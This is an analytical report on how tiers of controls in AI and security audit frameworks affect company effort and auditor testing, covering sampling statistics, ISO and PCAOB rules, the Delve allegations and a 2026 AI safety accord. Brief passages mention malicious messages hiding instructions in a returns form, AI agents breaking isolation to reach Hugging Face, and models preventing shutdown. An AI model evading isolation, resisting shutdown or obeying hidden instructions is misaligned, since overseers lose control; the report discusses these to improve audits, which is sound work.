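A scanner can check compliance with CISA's list by finding unpatched servers, whether or not their owners admit to having them. New York's rule was also compulsory, but it relied on employers to disclose that it applied to them. This suggests that labelling a control "mandatory" leads to little effort of any kind if nobody can see who is ignoring it. A requirement for human approval of refunds can also be ignored without anyone seeing.

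Researchers can't use New York's law to learn how a control's tier affects effort, because the city never moved the audit requirement up or down a ranking. They also can't tell whether audits displaced other safety work without knowing what the employers' staff would otherwise have done with the time.

### Inspections that reduced injuries

The best evidence that official checks can improve safety comes from factories and other workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that regulators had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Random selection matters because regulators often inspect the most dangerous workplaces, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

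In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. These figures imply that the average cost per injury was about 19% lower, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. This is only suggestive, because a few very expensive injuries can greatly affect total costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment, wages or firm survival.

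These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that firms responded only by improving their records. If they had, compensation costs should have stayed about the same, unless injured workers had become less likely to claim. The inspections must have changed something on the factory floor in at least some of these firms.

The result may not carry over to audits of AI systems. Safety inspectors can walk through a factory and see a missing guard on a machine, whereas an AI auditor may see mostly policies, settings and records. Inspectors can also fine a firm and order it to fix a hazard. An auditor paid by the company has less power and less reason to be strict. The study therefore supports having outsiders with authority inspect real work, which isn't how most certification works. It also doesn't test ranking, since every inspected workplace faced the same kind of inspection.

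### Measuring a change of tier

The table shows how far each body of evidence goes.

| Evidence | Does it compare different ranks? | Does it measure time spent on documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching of flaws on CISA's list | Yes | No |
| Problems in three security standards | No | Only a few accounts of audit preparation |
| Survey of 40 security professionals | No | No |
| New York City's hiring law | No | No, only the number of audits |
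| Random workplace inspections | No | No |

Only the patching studies test ranking, and they concern ordinary software flaws. None of this work measures how an AI control's tier affects the time companies spend on safety. A study of companies that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 could show whether certification increases paperwork, but it couldn't measure the effect of tiers because the standard doesn't rank its controls.

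AIUC-1 would be better to study because about a third of its compulsory controls need only a document, and AIUC revises the standard every quarter. When it moves a control between "may" and "should", researchers could compare companies that use the standard with similar companies that don't, before and after the change. In this invented example, AIUC makes a document-only control compulsory. The figures are average hours per company in each quarter.

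| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, companies using the standard | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Documents, other companies | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Testing, companies using the standard | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Testing, other companies | 20 | 22 | +2 |

The other companies show what would probably have happened without the new tier. Subtracting their changes gives an effect of 12 more hours on documents and five fewer on testing. The critics would be partly right, because five of the 12 extra hours came from testing. The other seven came from different work or a larger budget.

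The comparison group is essential because framework authors often promote a control after a serious incident. Companies might then work on that control because of the incident alone, just as news of an attack can make them patch a flaw before CISA lists it. Researchers should also start measuring before AIUC announces the change, since companies may begin preparing as soon as they hear.

If the change in testing hours has a standard deviation of 20 hours across companies, such a study would need only about 63 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-hour difference between the groups. Detecting a five-hour difference would take about 250 in each group.

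As with new applicants, AIUC could randomly choose which companies face the requirement a quarter early. Regulators have accepted similar randomisation. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a trial within a US programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, so an agency can randomise some decisions and still focus on the greatest dangers.

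Measuring only hours could mislead researchers, so they should also have outsiders attack the agents before and after the change. If documentation hours rise and the agents become harder to trick, the paperwork may have been worth the time.

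## Do audits test the most important controls hardest?

A company that spends more time on documents and less on tests still has to satisfy its auditor. If auditors tested the most important controls hardest, they would catch many safeguards that exist only on paper. The rules for auditing the accounts of US public companies require something close to this. But auditors often test controls by checking a small sample of records, which works badly for safeguards that rarely fail, however highly a checklist ranks them.

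### How financial auditors choose what to test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate. The auditor first works out what could go wrong in the accounts, then picks the controls that address those risks. The auditor should collect more evidence on a control if it is more likely to fail, or if its failure is more likely to lead to a serious error in the accounts.

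A history of errors, recent changes in staff, and a need for difficult judgements all make a control riskier. An automated control is usually less risky than one that depends on a person, provided the company manages its software well. By this reasoning, human approval of refunds needs more evidence than an automated refund cap, even if a checklist puts both in the same tier.

The PCAOB tells auditors to choose which controls to test by how well they address a risk "rather than on how the control is labeled". It is referring to types such as preventive and detective, but the same logic applies to a label like "critical". Auditors can also skip redundant controls, so if the $500 cap addresses the risk of wrong refunds, they can leave human approval untested. This fits the earlier figures, in which approval saves far less once the cap is in place.

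The method covers only the risk of errors in the accounts, which seriously limits its use for AI safety. A loss of $200,000 is too small to mislead investors in a retailer that earns $100 million a year, so an auditor could ignore the refund agent. A leak of customer records might not affect the accounts at all. Auditors of AI systems could borrow the method, but they would have to judge controls by the harm to customers and other people, which is much harder to add up.

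The PCAOB also ranks the kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide. The table applies this ranking, from weakest to strongest, to the two refund controls.

| Test | Refund cap | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the manager whether there is a cap | Ask reviewers how they check requests |
| Observation | Watch the agent handle a large request | Watch a reviewer at work |
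| Inspection | Read the payment tool's settings | Read the approval log |
| Re-performance | Request a refund of $501 | Judge the same requests again and compare the answers |

Inquiry, which means asking staff about a control, is never enough on its own. The strongest test takes a minute for the cap but hours for human approval. Human approval needs that test most, but an auditor who is short of time will be tempted to use a weaker one.

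### Where the checklist's tiers come in

Many US technology companies use SOC 2 reports to show customers that they protect data. For each report, an independent accountant tests the company's security controls against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The security criteria are the default, and a company can add others, such as privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, and describes the auditor's test of each control and the result.

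The company lists the controls, so if a retailer leaves human approval off its list, the auditor won't test it. The auditor decides how hard to test the listed controls. According to Linford & Co, an audit firm, an auditor who tests a sample has to decide how to pick it, how large to make it, and what failure rate to tolerate. Similarly, AIUC-1's "should" label brings a control into the audit but doesn't set the sample size.

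In ISO audits, the most important ranking comes after the test, when auditors classify failures to meet a requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, divides these failures into major and minor nonconformities. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. Several minor ones on the same issue can also count together as a major one. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities, but it only has to accept the company's plan for correcting minor ones.

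If the retailer's incident plan names an employee who has left, that is probably a minor finding. Most auditors would call it major if reviewers had stopped reading refund requests months ago. Neither grade depends on the control's tier, and ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each company select its own controls, has no tiers.

Financial auditors grade failures in a similar way. The PCAOB requires them to consider whether another control makes up for the one that failed, so a lapse in human approval is less serious if the $500 cap works. They must also judge a failure by the error it could cause, even if no error has happened yet. Both rules would improve AI audits. A retailer whose cap has been off for a month shouldn't get a better grade just because nobody exploited it.

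Auditors must be competent to make these judgements. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, covering conflicts of interest, staff competence and audit length. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the certification market being new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses special challenges.

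ISO/IEC 42006 devotes almost half its length to two annexes on audit time, but none of its headings is about which AI controls should be tested hardest. In a 40-hour audit of 40 controls, an equal split gives each control an hour. Judging 60 refunds again at five minutes each takes five hours, so the auditor would have to spend less time on other controls. A rule on total hours prevents a rushed audit, but the auditor still has to decide how to divide those hours among the controls.

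### What a sample can show

Under *AS 2315*, PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor sets a tolerable rate before testing a control. This is the highest share of failures that would still let the auditor rely on the control as planned. PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it, and 10% or more when they plan to rely on it less or have other evidence.

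If a control fails in a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | Chance that 25 items include a failure | Chance that 60 items include a failure | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.6% | About 30,000 |

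A sample of 25 with no failures is therefore good evidence that a control fails less than 10% of the time, but very weak evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. For low failure rates, the sample size needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so showing that a control fails a tenth as often requires a sample ten times as large.

The PCAOB's example matches the table. If the tolerable failure rate is 5% and a sample of 60 has no failures, the auditor may rely on the control. With two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover a single failure. If the true failure rate is 5%, a sample of 60 will have at most one failure 19% of the time, so a single failure should leave the auditor in some doubt.

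These numbers suit routine approvals, such as a rule that a manager must sign every refund above $1,000. There are many similar refunds, and each is either signed or unsigned. Most of the unsigned ones are still owed to customers, and PCAOB makes the same point about payments that lack a recorded approval. A company can tolerate a few missing signatures, so a sample of 60 is enough.

### Rare, clustered and provoked failures

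The refund agent's mistakes are much rarer than missing signatures. If it handles 400,000 requests a year, its 40 wrong refunds are only one in 10,000 requests, though they cost $200,000. An auditor who checks 25 requests has about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing even one wrong refund. If the checklist calls the control critical and the auditor doubles the sample, the chance rises to about 1 in 200. A higher tier can therefore add work for auditors without making them much more likely to find the problem.

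Auditors can do better by sampling from the larger refund requests. If 2,000 of the requests are for more than $1,000, and all 40 wrong refunds are among them, the failure rate in that group is 2%. A sample of 149 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refund.

The auditor doesn't need a sample to test the cap, because a search of the payment records will find every refund above $500. But checking every record doesn't help if the records leave out the problem. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who confirms all the debts in a company's books, which can't reveal debts the company never recorded. Similarly, an approval log doesn't show whether the reviewer read the request.

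Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose a software update lets refunds skip human approval for three days. Sixty refunds picked at random from the whole year have a 39% chance of including one from those days. If all sixty come from a single month, the chance drops to about 8%, because the auditor has to pick the right month. The PCAOB says the selection method should ideally cover the entire period. Reviewing a record of every change to the approval software would be better still.

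The arithmetic is least useful when someone is trying to make the control fail. Suppose reviewers skip 5% of refund requests but catch every false one they read, and fraudsters submit ten false requests a year for $5,000 each. If the reviewers skip requests at random, an average of half a false request gets through each year, at a cost of $2,500. If they skip everything that arrives late on a Friday and the fraudsters notice, all ten get through and cost $50,000.

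The failure rate is 5% either way. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of each failure as well as the count, which might reveal the Friday pattern. But a control can also have a perfect record because nobody attacked it that year, in which case the record is no guide to how well it would work under attack.

### What adversarial testing adds

In an adversarial test, the tester tries to make the control fail instead of waiting for an attack to appear in the records. This can be far more efficient than sampling. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 of the malicious messages that customers usually send, but one in five of those that hide their instructions in a returns form. An auditor would need to sample about 30,000 of the usual malicious messages to have a 95% chance of finding a miss, while a tester who thinks of trying the returns form would need 14 attempts for the same chance.

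Attackers can retry too. If an attack works 1% of the time, 299 attempts give a tester a 95% chance of seeing it work and a fraudster the same chance of a payout. The number of tests should therefore depend on how many attempts a real attacker could make. To be 95% confident that someone with 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success, a tester needs about 28,000 attempts with no successes. That many would be impractical for a human reviewer but is feasible for software.

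Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack the tester tried. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a tester may fail thousands of times only for lack of a good idea. Regular tests by outsiders, such as the quarterly ones in AIUC-1, help because testers can add new methods as they learn of them.

Sometimes the adversary is the AI system itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had communicated despite their supposed isolation. An auditor who checked only the settings, or a sample of uneventful runs, might have judged the isolation adequate. A better test would give agents a strong reason to get around the isolation and watch what they do.

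Adversarial tests show whether a control can fail, but auditors still need samples to see how often it fails in ordinary use. The retailer needs both to estimate its losses. Adversarial tests also work poorly for an incident plan, which may produce no records in a year without incidents. An auditor can ask for a drill instead. Without one, a highly ranked plan may pass an audit even though no one has ever used it.

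### The Delve allegations

An auditor's choice of tests matters only if someone carries them out. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of supplying fabricated audit evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer, who claims to work for one of Delve's customers, also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence.

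The main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver found the same stock sentence about device security in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. This is weak evidence of fraud, because many companies start from a template. The one exception is more interesting because that company had written its own detailed description of its security, yet according to DeepDelver its report had the same tests and conclusions as the others.

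The identical conclusions are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't fully test four controls because the events that would trigger them hadn't happened. These events included a security incident, a change in a key person's role and the loss of a customer. If 2% of companies lose a customer in a typical audit period, the chance that none of 259 did is about 0.5%.

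An innocent explanation is that these were drafts, and the auditors would have replaced the stock conclusions after testing. DeepDelver replies that the final reports it compared with their drafts differed only in the signature. That is a strong reply if the comparison is accurate and the examples are typical.

IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further claims that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. Logging is one of the six outcomes that NIST's draft profile ranks highest in all three of its areas. If the claims are true, nobody properly tested logging despite its high rank.

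Delve denies faking evidence or signing audit reports. It says its software provides templates and helps customers organise their evidence, while independent, licensed firms issue the reports. It also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system.

Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, was more apologetic in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and that it had stopped any automation that touched audit work and was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards. But Kaushik also called the posts a smear campaign, built on fabricated claims and on data that an attacker had stolen after buying the service under false pretences.

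The attacker's motives matter less than whether the documents are real. The leaked file seems genuine, since Kaushik calls it "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so the dispute is mostly about what it proves. If new auditors tested the same controls over a similar period in the repeat audits and reached the same conclusions, Delve's defence would look much stronger.

In April 2026, Hills reported for the news site Villpress that the start-up investor Y Combinator had asked Delve to leave its programme because trust had broken down. Hills described the allegations as still contested, and an investor's decision isn't a finding of fraud. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes guidance for accountants who check other firms' audits. According to the article, firms are doing more SOC 2 work, which makes these checks more important.

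The problem may extend beyond Delve. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that Delve may have scaled up an existing weakness, as software vendors competed to cut audit work from months to days. DeepDelver says Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 report to $6,000 and offered to include ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole price went to the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour. A buyer who learns that a supplier paid so little should ask what the auditor did.

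### Grading the audit as well as the control

A certificate rarely shows a customer whether the auditor asked a manager about the refund cap or tried to break it. Graded assurance levels would make this visible. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of the companies developing the most advanced AI. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Defense Department's labels of low, medium and high confidence are a simpler version of the same idea.

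An assurance level ranks how rigorous an audit is, so it can't replace a tier, which ranks how important a control is. A company could earn a high assurance level because its auditor thoroughly tested unimportant controls. The two would work better together. For example, a framework could require an adversarial test for every technical control in its top tier, a sample of records for the middle tier, and only a document review for the bottom tier. The tier would then determine how hard the auditor tests each control, which it rarely does now.

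This would work only if the top tier were short. If it were as long as the Australian government's, auditors would have to choose among the top criteria themselves or use weaker tests for each.

### Six companies and a deadline

The largest new demand on AI auditors comes from an accord that President Trump signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

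By 31 December 2026, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no penalties for missing the date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

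No published text ranks these controls, and the minimum standards haven't come out yet. Those standards will create a compulsory tier, so the most important decision will be what to include in them. If they require a written incident plan but leave adversarial tests optional, the companies will have the same incentive as a retailer that pays for the missing "shoulds" first.

Under the deadlines, the companies also have to hire auditors up to a month before they know what the auditors will check. An accounting firm would be a good choice if the standards mostly cover governance and records, but a poor one if they require someone to break a model's safeguards. The companies could avoid this problem by hiring a team with both skills or letting the auditor bring in specialists later.

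The standards will also need to specify what evidence is enough. Suppose they require a way to shut down a model that misbehaves. One auditor might read the procedure, another might watch a drill, and a third might test whether the model can prevent the shutdown. The companies they audited could all report that they had passed.
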